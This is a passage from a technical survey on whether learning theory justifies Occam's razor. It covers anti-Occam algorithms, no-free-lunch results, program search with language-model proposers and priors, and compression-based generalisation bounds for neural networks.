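The philosopher Daniel Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, stated the counting objection as a theorem. An Occam algorithm works by restricting the learner to a limited number of the simplest hypotheses, and the proof uses only their number. Herrmann defined an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that keeps the same number of the most complex hypotheses, and showed that the same sample size is enough. He argued that if the original theorem justified Occam's razor, this one would justify preferring complex hypotheses.

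There are about a million 20-bit inputs, and 2^1,048,576 functions that label each input 0 or 1. Suppose a function's complexity is the length of its shortest program. An Occam learner might keep the 2^200 simplest functions, and an anti-Occam learner the 2^200 most complex. For either learner, the union bound guarantees that a kept function that fits 10,000 examples has a true error of at most 1.4 per cent.

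In a 2018 conference abstract, Herrmann explains why the two theorems do not conflict. Under both, a learner succeeds if it can restrict itself to a small enough set of hypotheses and still be sure of returning one that is approximately correct. It can be sure of that only if the set contains a hypothesis close enough to the target to fit the sample, whatever the target is. Herrmann calls this a similarity property and says that the results depend mainly on this unstated assumption.

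Keinath-Esmail and Louis answer that an Occam algorithm does not need the similarity property. Its length limit depends on the target's length and is always high enough to include the target. A learner who does not know the target's length can start at zero and raise the limit until a hypothesis fits, whereas an anti-Occam learner has no guarantee of finding one.

In the 20-bit example, suppose the target is parity, which has a short program. A function whose shortest program is nearly as long as possible must agree with parity on close to half of all inputs, because if it agreed on far more or far fewer, it would have a shorter description. It therefore fits 10,000 random examples with a probability of roughly 2^(−10,000), so even among 2^200 such functions, it is very unlikely that any fits.

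Keinath-Esmail and Louis also consider an anti-Occam learner that knows a minimum length for the target and keeps every function at least that long. This set contains the target, but also almost every other function. For an error of 1 per cent and δ = 0.01, the union bound requires about 73 million examples, around 70 times the number of possible inputs. For a learner restricted to the 2^200 simplest functions, it requires about 14,300.

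Another criticism is that "the most complex hypotheses" may not exist. Anyone can make a program longer by adding useless lines, so there is no longest one. Measuring each function by its shortest program avoids this problem, but finding those programs is NP-hard for some kinds of hypothesis. In the original 1987 setting, hypotheses accept inputs of any length, so there are infinitely many functions and, even by this measure, no most complex one.

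In a comment he later added to his note, Shalizi sympathises with much of the reply but thinks it unfair to call Herrmann's algorithms ill-defined. He says they seem well-defined but depend on the representation, as the original Occam algorithms do. He has a point for 20-bit inputs, because the list of functions is finite and so has a last entry, however hard it is to compute. But if the hypotheses accept inputs of any length, the list has no last entry, and the algorithms are ill-defined.

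Keinath-Esmail and Louis concede that this dispute does not settle the larger question, because any small set of hypotheses works if the learner knows that it contains the target. In their whimsical example, a learner who knows that the target's serial number is a Ramanujan prime can learn the target from a modest sample. For learners without such knowledge, they recommend sorting hypotheses by length as a practical way to search, since length cannot fall below zero and few hypotheses are short. They allow that other quantities with a natural minimum could be used instead.

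Herrmann also complained that the existence of an Occam algorithm implied learnability but not the reverse, and said the reverse would be more interesting. Board and Pitt had proved the reverse for many classes in 1990. Keinath-Esmail and Louis still agree with Herrmann that Occam algorithms give no epistemic justification for the razor, because Board and Pitt's result shows only that an Occam algorithm exists, not that it learns better than the alternatives. They read the 1987 paper's remarks about the razor as "decorative prose". They note that one of that paper's four authors later described Occam algorithms as considering a "small" class, without mentioning simplicity.

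### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out any general argument for simplicity. The best-known version shows that no learner does better than guessing on average if every possible target counts equally. With 20-bit inputs, for example, this holds because exactly half of the functions that fit the learner's examples give any particular unseen input the label 1, however many examples it has seen. Later versions show that every learner fails on some source where a different learner succeeds.

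Yet the program-length bound holds for every source, including the ones on which a learner fails. The two results are compatible because the bound limits a program's error only if the program fits the data, and there may be no short program that fits. If the target is chosen at random from all functions of 20 bits, its labels on 10,000 different inputs are coin tosses. The learner almost certainly needs a program about as long as the list of labels to fit them, and the bound for that program is vacuous.

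The general claim that simple theories predict well is therefore false. For most conceivable targets, every simple theory predicts badly, and this soon becomes clear because no simple theory fits the data. In 1999 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos considered a narrower claim, which he called the second razor: of two hypotheses with the same training error, the simpler one is likely to have the lower true error. Domingos rejected it on no-free-lunch grounds, since for every domain where the simpler hypothesis is more accurate there is another where it is less accurate. Sterkenburg agrees.

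The length bound does not justify the second razor, because it gives only an upper limit on each program's error. In the coin-toss example at the beginning, the first-bit program fitted the sample as well as the longer majority program, but only the majority program was right on every input. A learner must assume that short targets are more common to conclude that the shorter program is probably right, as in Chan and Cotterell's analysis of targets drawn from the prior.

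The no-free-lunch theorems are also consistent with SRM, whose error approaches that of the best program in a universal language for every source. When there are infinitely many possible inputs, the theorems exclude a comparable guarantee for all functions, even if the sample size may depend on the target. SRM's guarantee covers only functions that some program computes. We can list all programs and give each a positive weight, but no list contains every function on an infinite set of inputs.

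Keinath-Esmail and Louis argue that a bias towards simplicity works well on structured data. For them, the question is why the data people care about should be so simple, which concerns the world rather than the method.

### Simplicity as a means to an end

Sterkenburg defends a preference for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. In his core argument, a learner wants a guarantee that, whatever the source of the data, training errors will be close to true errors and choosing the hypothesis with the lowest training error will give nearly the best one in its class. By the main theorem of statistical learning theory, a class has this guarantee if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and a smaller VC dimension makes the guarantee stronger. The learner therefore has a reason to express what they already know as a class with the smallest VC dimension they can manage.

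In this argument, simplicity is a property of the class, measured by its VC dimension. Sterkenburg considers this measure more robust than the length of a single hypothesis because it doesn't change when the hypotheses are rewritten in another language. Shalizi's set of gigantic programs is simple by this measure, with a VC dimension of at most 10. The class of sine curves is not simple, even though a single adjustable number specifies each curve, because together the curves shatter sets of points of any size and so have an infinite VC dimension. Some philosophers would rather not call this simplicity, but Sterkenburg holds that it is one reasonable meaning of the word among others.

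Taken to its limit, the advice to choose a small class would lead to a class with one hypothesis and nothing to learn. The guarantee is also relative to the class, so even the best hypothesis in a badly chosen class may be poor. Knowledge of the subject is usually a reason to choose a larger class, and when little is known, there may be no plausible small class.

The October 2025 paper therefore extends the argument to regularisation, in which a learner accepts a worse fit in exchange for a simpler hypothesis. SRM does this by arranging hypothesis classes in a sequence and penalising those with a higher VC dimension more heavily. The argument may then be circular, because whoever arranges the sequence decides which hypotheses are preferred. In *Simple Models in Complex Worlds*, Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco (2022) ask whether preferring simpler models always helps a learner approach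 the truth. Sterkenburg reports that their bound for SRM was better than their bound for minimising training error alone when the data came from the simple class, but worse when the data came from the complex class. The philosopher John Norton goes further and holds that appeals to simplicity in induction always stand in for particular background facts.

One possible answer is that SRM eventually reaches the lowest possible error whether or not the truth is simple, if its classes can approximate every hypothesis. Sterkenburg finds this guarantee too weak. When the possible inputs can be listed one by one, a learner that memorises its examples and answers 0 to everything else also eventually reaches the lowest possible error, although we would not call this learning.

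His own answer borrows the idea of luckiness from Grünwald's work on MDL: a preference can bring a large gain if it suits the source and only a very small loss if it does not. He considers 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. For 20,000 examples and δ = 0.05, minimising training error over the largest class gives an error margin of 7.2 percentage points, ignoring a constant factor common to all the margins given here. With SRM, the margin is 4.0 points if the best hypothesis is in the 25th class and 7.3 points if it appears only in the last.

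The same thing happens with program length. Suppose 2^1,000 programs have codewords of 1,000 bits each. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound for any program that fits them is 6.98 per cent. If we instead use the first bit as a flag, we can give 2^50 favourites codewords of 51 bits and the rest codewords of 1,001 bits. The bound for a favourite then falls to 0.40 per cent, while the bound for the others stays at 6.98 per cent to two decimal places.

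A small loss does not help if the guarantee was already too weak to use. Sterkenburg adds that the learner can usually tell whether it was. If SRM returns a hypothesis from an early class with low training error, the margin is small and the learner has reason to trust the hypothesis. If the training error is high or the hypothesis comes from a late class, the learner has reason to start again with different classes. He grants that drawing a conclusion from a single sample requires a further principle, such as Ronald Fisher's argument that either training error and true error are close or something very improbable has happened.

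This justifies a weaker principle than the traditional razor. It supports fixing an order of preference in advance and accepting later hypotheses only if they fit better. It does not determine which hypotheses should come first, and the flag works as well for 2^50 complicated hypotheses as for 2^50 simple ones. When each program forms its own class, as in the program-length bound, all the classes have the same VC dimension and only their weights differ. Sterkenburg's argument for calling the preference one for simplicity then no longer applies, because he does not accept description length as a robust measure of simplicity. The reason for giving short programs the largest weights has to come from knowledge of the subject, or from experience that the language suits it.

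The defence also covers only prediction. The philosopher Kevin Kelly objects that Occam's razor is supposed to help scientists select the true theory, and that people act on their theories, which can change the source of later data. Sterkenburg accepts both points as limits of statistical learning theory itself.

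## Can a short program be found in practice?

The sample-size results assume that the learner can find a short program that fits the data, however long the search takes. Trying every possible program takes too long once programs are more than a few characters long. Practical learners therefore rely on shortcuts suited to a particular kind of problem, or on a language model to propose promising programs.

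### Trying every program in order of length

Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, write the shortest-fitting-program rule as a search. ("ERM" is empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the hypothesis with the lowest training error.)

1. Fix an alphabet and a time limit.
2. Go through all strings of one character, then all strings of two characters, and so on, in alphabetical order within each length.
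3. Skip any string that does not compile.
4. Run each remaining program on the training inputs, and reject it at its first wrong answer or timeout.
5. Return the first program that gets every example right.

The ASCII alphabet has 128 characters, so there are 128^10, or about 1.2 × 10^21, strings of ten characters. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 37,000 years to check them all.

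The data requirement is modest by comparison. A ten-character program has 70 bits, and because ASCII strings do not form a prefix code, about 8 more are needed to specify its length. With δ = 0.01, about 5,800 examples guarantee an error of at most 1 per cent. An eleventh character adds about 500 examples but multiplies the number of programs to search by 128.

### A time limit instead of the exact minimum

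A faster computer would not make the search exact, because no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. The search therefore needs a time limit, and it may reject a short, slow program that would have fitted the data. It returns the shortest fitting program that finishes within the limit.

The guarantee still holds if the learner misses a shorter program, because the bound uses the length of whatever program the learner returns. The longer program only makes the bound looser. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) likewise uses the length of an actual prefix code as a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity.

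The time limit becomes part of the hypothesis, so the learner has to fix it in advance too. Chan and Cotterell assign a special error output to any program that runs out of time, so each program defines a function on all inputs. A timeout on a new input then counts as a mistake like any other.

### Few examples, many candidates

Parity with hidden positions shows how much the data needed to identify a short program can differ from the computation needed to find it. Each input has b random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits at k fixed positions are 1. The learner does not know the positions. There are C(b, k) possible sets of positions, so specifying the right one takes log₂ C(b, k) bits, or about 44 bits for ten positions out of 100.

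Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong parity fits n examples with probability 2^(−n). By the union bound, 51 examples are enough to rule out every wrong set of ten positions with 99 per cent confidence. The table gives the same calculation for other values of k, with b = 100.

| Hidden positions | Possible sets | Sufficient examples | Search time at a billion sets a second | Square root of number of sets |
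|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | 24 | under a millisecond | 402 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 51 | 5 hours | 4.2 million |
| 20 | 5.4 × 10^20 | 76 | 17,000 years | 23 billion |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10^29 | 103 | 3 trillion years | 320 trillion |

Parity has a shortcut because the hidden set can be found by solving linear equations. Each position has an unknown that is 1 if the position belongs to the hidden set and 0 if it does not. Each example gives one equation, because the label determines whether the unknowns at the input's 1s add up to an odd or an even number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out this system of equations, which Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method, can solve. For 100 positions, 107 examples determine all the unknowns with 99 per cent confidence, whatever k is, and solving for them takes roughly a million elementary steps.

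The shortcut fails if even a few labels are wrong, because the equations then contradict each other. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports that theorists believe learning noisy parity takes on the order of b^k steps, even with very slight noise. Several cryptographic schemes depend on this being true.

### The limit for gradient descent

A learner that guesses nine of the ten positions correctly still gets only half of the labels right, the same as one that guesses none, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is close. This is a serious problem for any method that works by gradual improvement.

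Theorists study such methods with the statistical query model, in which the learner receives only averages over the source, not individual examples. A query might request how often the label equals the third bit, and each answer may be off by up to a tolerance τ. The squares of a query's correlations with the different parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation above τ. For all the others, the same answer is within tolerance. At a tolerance of 1 per cent, one query can test at most 10,000 of the 1.7 × 10^13 sets of ten positions, so a learner needs more than a billion queries to cover them.

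Singhal and colleagues use this argument to find a minimum number of examples for a simplified form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train neural networks. At each step, their learner picks one parameter of the network and draws a fresh batch of examples. For each example, it computes how the training loss would change with that parameter and rounds the result to r bits. It averages the rounded numbers and adjusts the parameter accordingly. These rounded numbers are its only access to the data. If such a learner reaches an error of at most 1/4 with probability at least 5/6 for each of N possible parities, the number of examples it uses must be at least of order

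√N / 2^r.

The square root comes from counting queries. The proof replaces q examples with about Q = q·2^r statistical queries, each with a tolerance of about 1/√Q. Each query can then test about Q parities, so together they can test about Q². That total must be at least N, so Q must be at least about √N.

The result depends heavily on the precision. For ten hidden positions and r = 8, the minimum is about 16,000 examples, ignoring an unknown constant. For r = 16 it is 63, fewer than Gaussian elimination uses. Real training also adjusts all the parameters at once and reuses its examples. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) proves that when the gradients are precise enough relative to the batch size, SGD can simulate any algorithm that learns from examples, including Gaussian elimination. The limit therefore applies to learning from coarse averages,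 not to all gradient-based learning.

Most practical methods learn from averages. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) lists only a few exceptions, namely variants of Gaussian elimination, hashing and bucketing.

Ordinary networks can still learn small parities. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two to four hidden positions. In every case, at least a fifth of the runs at some learning rate found the right positions within 100,000 steps. The error usually stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then fell suddenly, although the gradient had been strengthening the right positions all along. For k hidden positions among b bits, the number of steps grew roughly as b raised to a power proportional to k, which is close to the statistical-query limit. At that rate, finding ten positions among 100 would take far too many steps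 to be practical.

Training on the intermediate steps of a calculation can remove the obstacle. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) considers parities in which k grows in proportion to b. No learner in the paper's gradient model can do better than guess from labels alone with a polynomial number of examples and queries. A transformer that also trains on these steps learns the parity, with batches slightly larger than b².

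### Letting a language model propose programs

Singhal and colleagues looked for a way to keep the small data requirement without the exhaustive search. Their method, LLM-PV ("propose and verify"), splits 200 labelled examples equally into training and validation sets. They give a language model the training examples and prompt it for a concise Python function that explains them. The model produces up to five candidates. The method discards duplicates and programs that crash, runs the rest on the validation examples and returns the one with the fewest mistakes. The model never receives the validation results.

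They tried the method on 13 tasks and measured accuracy on 10,000 new examples, with equal numbers of each label. The table covers nine of the tasks, with inputs of length 100. The small transformers have between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, and their column gives the best of six results, which include both training from scratch and fine-tuning. The other columns use OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking, and "tools" means the model could run code while working on its answer.

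| Task | Small transformers | GPT-5 predicts labels, with tools | GPT-5 writes programs, no tools | GPT-5 writes programs, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 100 bits | 52% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity of 10 hidden bits | 51% | 79% | 50% | 100% |
| Does the input contain 10101010? | 59% | 51% | 65% | 100% |
| Are two kinds of bracket balanced? | 53% | 59% | 80% | 100% |
| Parity after one step of a cellular automaton | 51% | 46% | 50% | 100% |
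| Is the number prime? | 59% | 62% | 53% | 100% |
| Is the number plus 47 prime? | 60% | 56% | 64% | 81% |
| Does a graph have many separate parts? | 66% | 51% | 51% | 97% |
| Parity of the input's SHA-256 hash | 51% | 46% | 50% | 50% |

With tools, the method scored 100 per cent on ten of the 13 tasks. Standard methods such as random forests and support vector machines mostly scored close to chance, as did two automated machine-learning agents that also used GPT-5-Thinking with tools but returned trained predictors instead of explicit rules. However, a genetic algorithm reached 87 per cent on recognising palindromes.

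More data did not help a transformer with 75 million parameters. After training on 100,000 examples of ten-bit parity, it got 99.8 per cent of them right but only 50.7 per cent of new ones.

The ability to run code accounted for most of the difference. Without it, GPT-5-Thinking fully solved only the parity of all bits. The record of its reasoning on ten-bit parity shows that it set up and solved the linear equations, which is one of the few methods outside the statistical query model. On primality, it tried rules about digits, then remainders, and finally wrote the well-known Miller–Rabin test, so it did some of its searching before submitting any of the five candidates.

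Results also depended on the model. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, with tools, solved eight tasks completely but scored only 53 per cent on the cellular automaton. Three open-weight models with 30 to 33 billion parameters, running without tools, scored close to chance on most tasks. On five ordinary tables of data, such as census records used to predict income, LLM-PV did about as well as standard methods.

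The hash task shows that a short program can exist but be almost impossible to find. Python's standard library includes SHA-256, so a program for the task needs only a line or two. But the labels look like coin tosses to anyone who hasn't guessed which function produced them, and no partial guess scores better than another.

Singhal and colleagues express the number of proposals a search needs in terms of p, the probability that a single proposed program has an error of at most ε. About ln(2/δ)/p proposals are enough to include such a program with probability 1 − δ/2, so the number grows with 1/p rather than with 128^L, the number of strings of L characters. Five proposals are enough at δ = 0.01 only if p is at least 65 per cent. Nobody knows p beforehand, and it may fall sharply as programs become longer or less familiar.

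### A language model as the prior

A language model can also replace the code that measures program length, as in Chan and Cotterell's work. The model assigns a probability to each token of a program, given the tokens before it, and to stopping at the end. The product of these probabilities is the program's probability p(h). The probabilities of all finite programs sum to at most 1, so they form a prior, and ln(1/p(h)) replaces |h| ln 2 in the bound.

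Ten-bit parity shows how many bits this can save. The compact Python program that Singhal and colleagues use as a reference has about 103 characters, or 721 bits. As a sequence of 49 Python tokens from a set of 64, it takes 294 bits. If a language model gave each token an average probability of 1/4 (the geometric mean), it would take 98 bits. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the error bounds for these three lengths are 50, 21 and 7 per cent, ignoring the few bits that mark the program's end. If the ten positions are chosen at random, no prior can bring the average code length below 44 bits.

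Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, apply the idea to prompts. Their hypotheses are instructions to a fixed Gemini model that classifies online comments as hate speech or not, and the prior is the model's own probability for each instruction. With a short description of the task placed before it, "Is this hate speech?" counted as 25 bits. Its test error was 11 per cent, and the bound on that error, at 90 per cent confidence, was 47 per cent, barely below the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. A wordier prompt that they optimised only for accuracy counted as 120 bits. Its training error was lower, at 9 per cent against 13, but its test error was 14 per cent and its bound, for the same number of examples, was 95 per cent.

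### Keeping the prior independent of the sample

A prior has to be chosen without seeing the sample, and this rule is easy to break when a language model supplies the prior. Putting the labelled examples in the prompt amounts to choosing the code after seeing the data. The model could then write a program that stores those examples in a lookup table. Given that prompt, the program may have a probability close to 1, and so a code length of almost zero bits, but it predicts nothing about other inputs.

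One remedy is to let the model search with the examples in its prompt, then compute p(h) with a prompt that leaves them out. The bound covers every program that fits, however the learner found it, so only the scoring has to be independent of the sample.

The other remedy is a separate validation set. The training examples may influence the model in any way, because its proposals are already fixed when the validation examples come into use. For the five candidates of LLM-PV, the union bound guarantees that any candidate with no mistakes on the 100 validation examples has an error of at most

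ln(5/δ)/100,

or 6.2 per cent at δ = 0.01. The length of the program no longer matters. The length bound for the 721-bit parity program is vacuous with all 200 examples. Scoring the program with a prior and using all 200 examples would match 6.2 per cent only if p(h) were at least 1 in 2,500, or about 11 bits.

Singhal and colleagues state a more general guarantee that allows for validation errors. With five candidates and 100 validation examples, it adds 39 percentage points to ε, so it is much weaker when a candidate makes no errors.

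Validation uses up data, and the guarantee holds only if the validation results do not influence the proposals. The limit rises slowly with the number of candidates, from 6.2 per cent with five to 11.5 per cent with 1,000.

Madras and colleagues also tried using some of the data to choose the prior. Their theorem excludes those examples from the sample size. On the hate-speech task, a prior learned from earlier successful prompts gave a bound of 59 per cent, worse than the 47 per cent from the handwritten description.

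The bound still holds if a language model's training data described the target, because the bound applies to any target and any prior that does not depend on which examples the source happens to produce. A model that can already produce the Miller–Rabin test has a good prior for primality. The guarantee would fail if the model had memorised the sample's labelled examples, which is a real possibility with public datasets.

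Chan and Cotterell keep the prior and the sample apart in a setting where the learner chooses its examples. They show a language model one or more initial examples, take its distribution over programs as the prior, and draw 64 test inputs separately. Programs that give the same outputs on all 64 inputs form a group. The learner repeatedly asks for the correct output on the input that should best separate the groups, and stops when one group has more than half of the remaining probability.

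The learner may need few labels. If the target's group has a prior probability of one in a million and every answer provides at least one bit of information, 19 questions are enough, however small the permitted error. The test set still has to grow as the permitted error shrinks, but most of its inputs need no label.

In tests on 1,114 Python functions, six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters started from one example and found a correct program in 17 to 33 per cent of runs. An agent that chose its own questions without an explicit prior succeeded in 6 to 25 per cent of runs, and did better with only one of the models. In 13 to 49 per cent of runs, depending on the model, none of the sampled programs fitted the answers. In another 34 to 63 per cent, the learner settled on a wrong program, often because the model had given a wrong group of programs far too much probability from the start.

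The error bound holds even when the prior is overconfident. A program with a prior probability of one in a thousand that agrees with the target on all 64 inputs is still guaranteed an error of at most 18 per cent at δ = 0.01. But the learner checks only the few inputs it queries, so with a poor prior it often returns a program that the guarantee does not cover.

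## How are the bits in a trained neural network counted?

Gradient descent avoids a search through short programs, but it returns very long ones. A network with a billion 16-bit weights, written out number by number, is a program of 16 billion bits. The noise-free bound on its error rate falls below 100 per cent only with more than about 11 billion training examples, and below the 50 per cent of a coin toss only with more than about 22 billion. But many of those 16 billion bits hardly affect the predictions, so a much shorter program may compute nearly the same function.

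We can treat the code as a message from a sender, who has the trained network, to a receiver, who has to rebuild it. The message can leave out anything both had before the source produced the sample, such as the architecture, the training software or the seed of a random number generator. |h| is the number of bits in the message.

### Fewer and coarser weights

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. The message lists these values once and then records which one each weight takes. With 16 permitted values, a weight needs 4 bits, or fewer on average if some values are much more common than others. Pruning sets the least useful weights to zero, so the message must encode the positions and values of the remaining weights. Suppose pruning keeps a tenth of a network's million 32-bit weights, and quantisation reduces those to 4 bits each. Their positions take about 469,000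 bits and their values another 400,000, so the message shrinks from 32 million bits to under 900,000. Both methods require the sender and receiver to agree in advance on the architecture and the message format.

Such messages are often still too long. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training examples, and a plain list of their labels takes 166,000 bits. The pruned and quantised networks that Blier and Ollivier (2018) cite in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* took more than 14 million bits. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Requential Coding* that the length of such codes grows with the number of weights, however little the network has learned. A billion-weight network trained on only a few examples must have a short description, because the receiver could repeat the training. But few of the network's weights are near zero,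 and rounding them too coarsely would change its predictions.

### Training in a random subspace

One can train a network with D weights by adjusting only d numbers, where d is much smaller than D. The weights are

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and w is the list of d numbers that training adjusts. Sender and receiver share the architecture and a seed, from which each can generate θ₀ and P, so the message contains only w.

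Harder tasks need a larger d. Blier and Ollivier calculate code lengths from earlier experiments with a small image classifier. The classifier reached 90 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits with 290 adjustable numbers, which take 9,280 bits at 32 bits each. On CIFAR-10 it needed 2,900 numbers, or 92,800 bits, to reach 70 per cent accuracy.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, combine the subspace with quantisation. Their method learns L permitted values together with w, and gives the more common values shorter codewords. The message then has at most

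⌈d·H(p)⌉ + L·(16 + ⌈log₂ d⌉) + 2 bits,

where H(p) is the entropy of the frequencies with which the values occur. The middle term covers the permitted values and their frequencies. Suppose d is 1,000 and there are four permitted values, one of which accounts for 70 per cent of the numbers and the others for 10 per cent each. The message has 1,463 bits, compared with 32,000 at full precision. The learner may choose d and L after seeing the data if the message states them, which adds only a few bits.

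If the receiver already has a capable network, the message only has to describe a change to it. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* adapts a safety classifier with 8 billion weights by training one number in each of its 32 layers. At 2 bits each, these numbers take 64 bits. Standard quantisation also stores a 16-bit scale for every layer, which brings the total to 576 bits. Using a single scale for the whole network reduces the total to 80. Stating the message's length, which makes the code a prefix code, adds 11 bits. The 8 billion original weights add nothing, provided that whoever trained them did not use the sample.

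### From a code length to a KL divergence

A single network with unrounded weights has no finite code length because, as *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) explains, a prior over a continuous range of weights gives every individual network probability zero. But when many nearby networks predict equally well, any of them will do, and *bits-back coding* uses this freedom to shorten the message.

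Suppose the prior P gives 1,024 hypotheses equal weight, so that each has a 10-bit codeword, and 64 of them fit the data equally well. The sender also has an unrelated message to send, which looks like random bits.

1. The sender uses the next six bits of the unrelated message to pick one of the 64 hypotheses.
2. The sender transmits the 10-bit codeword of that hypothesis, followed by the training labels, encoded with its help.
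3. The receiver, who has the inputs, decodes the hypothesis and the labels. Repeating the learning procedure then gives the receiver the same 64 hypotheses.
4. The position of the chosen hypothesis among the 64 gives the receiver the six bits of the unrelated message.

Transmitting the hypothesis took 10 bits, but 6 of them also conveyed part of the unrelated message, so the net length is 4 bits. In general, let Q be the distribution from which the sender picks. Picking h uses log₂(1/Q(h)) bits of the unrelated message and transmitting h takes log₂(1/P(h)) bits, so the net length is log₂(Q(h)/P(h)). Its average over Q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(Q‖P), also called relative entropy. *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding* (2019) describes the same method for compressing data in general. Hinton and van Camp used the idea in 1993 to measure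 the information in a network's weights.

The PAC-Bayes bound uses this net cost in place of program length. Let g(h) be the generalisation gap of h, and choose a number λ > 0 before seeing the data. With natural logarithms, the proof goes as follows:

1. For any one hypothesis fixed in advance, the average of exp(λg(h) − λ²/(8n)) over samples is at most 1. This is the calculation behind Hoeffding's inequality.
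2. The average therefore stays at most 1 if we also average over hypotheses drawn from P. A non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the average over P is at most 1/δ.
3. To turn the average over P into an average over Q, multiply each term by P(h)/Q(h). This subtracts ln(Q(h)/P(h)), the net bits-back cost, from the exponent.
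4. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. So the average of λg(h) − λ²/(8n) over Q is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ), for every Q at once.

Dividing by λ shows that the average gap under Q is at most (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λ/(8n). The best λ would make this √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)), but it depends on Q, which the learner chooses after seeing the data. The version by the computer scientist David McAllester, which Lotfi and colleagues quote, avoids this problem at a small cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

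average true error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) ).

If Q puts all its probability on a single hypothesis h, no bits come back and KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(h)), which is |h| ln 2 for a prefix code. This gives the program-length bound with slightly larger constants. For a 400-bit program with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this bound adds 12.1 percentage points to the training error, compared with 11.9 for the agnostic bound. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) notes that a weighted union bound gives the same kind of result for a single hypothesis. But PAC-Bayes can also account for other properties of a network, such as its tolerance of noise in the weights.

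If Q is spread over many networks, the bound covers the average error of networks drawn from Q, but not necessarily the error of any particular network. The work on language-model judges uses a Q with a single hypothesis so that the guarantee applies to the judge in use.

In Blier and Ollivier's experiments, the bits-back code did worse than they had expected. With independent Gaussian noise on each weight, the code used 89,000 bits to send the CIFAR-10 labels and the network together. That is about half the length of the plain list of labels, but the network's test accuracy was below 70 per cent.

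### Coding the training process

The receiver can also rebuild a network by repeating its training. *Prequential coding*, based on the statistician Philip Dawid's 1984 work, sends the training labels one at a time to a receiver that already has the inputs. Before each label is sent, the sender and receiver both compute the current model's prediction. A label with predicted probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. Both sides then update their copies of the model with that label. After the last label, the receiver has the final model without having been sent any weights.

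A simple learner illustrates the arithmetic. It ignores the inputs and predicts that the next label is 1 with probability (number of 1s so far + 1)/(number of labels so far + 2).

| Label | Predicted probability of that label | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 4/5 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 1/6 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 5/7 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 7/9 | 0.36 |

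The total is 6.17 bits, compared with 8 for a plain list. The final model predicts a 1 with probability 0.8.

For a neural network, the sender and receiver must share the architecture, the starting weights, the optimiser and its settings, the rule for when to stop training, and the seed for every random choice. Blier and Ollivier sent the labels in blocks and retrained the network between blocks. On CIFAR-10 the whole message took 45,300 bits, about half as many as with the bits-back code, and the final network had a test accuracy of 93 per cent. On 60,000 handwritten digits it took 4,100 bits, against 199,000 for the plain list. Much of the message's length comes from the early labels, when the network has seen few examples. On CIFAR-10, the running total stayed above that of the plain list for the first 5,000 labels.

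These figures cannot directly replace |h| in the program-length bound, because this receiver has the training inputs, which are part of the sample. Given those inputs, a very short program can output 1 on each of them and 0 everywhere else. If the correct label is always 1, that program fits the sample perfectly and may be wrong on every new input. One remedy is to encode the inputs too. The prequential code for a language model does this, because the text is both input and label.

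The message then becomes very long. Qiu and colleagues calculate that its expected length is the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's current one, summed over all training steps. Even if the model predicts perfectly, the message has to encode the unpredictable part of every sentence. For language models with 100 million weights and 2 billion training tokens, the prequential code was longer than a plain list of the weights at 32 bits each.

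### Why subtracting the data is not a code for the model

A prequential message conveys both the data and the final model. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) estimates the model's description length by subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the data under the final model from the length of the message. Blier and Ollivier interpret this difference as the information that the weights contain about the data. On a plot of loss during training, it is the area under the curve and above the final loss.

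In the eight-label example, the final model would need 4.58 bits for the same sequence, which leaves 1.59 bits for the model. No receiver could rebuild the model from 1.59 bits. There are nine possible final models, one for each number of 1s from 0 to 8, and the subtraction gives each between 1.3 and 2.0 bits. If these were the lengths of codewords, the weights 2^(−length) would sum to 3.1, while Kraft's inequality allows at most 1.

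Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, explain why this reasoning fails. Up to small terms, the Kolmogorov complexity of the model equals that of the model and data together minus that of the data given the model. The prequential calculation replaces both terms in this subtraction with upper bounds, and the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound on the model's complexity. Even if it were, a program of that length that outputs the model might take far longer to run than the original training.

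### Requential coding

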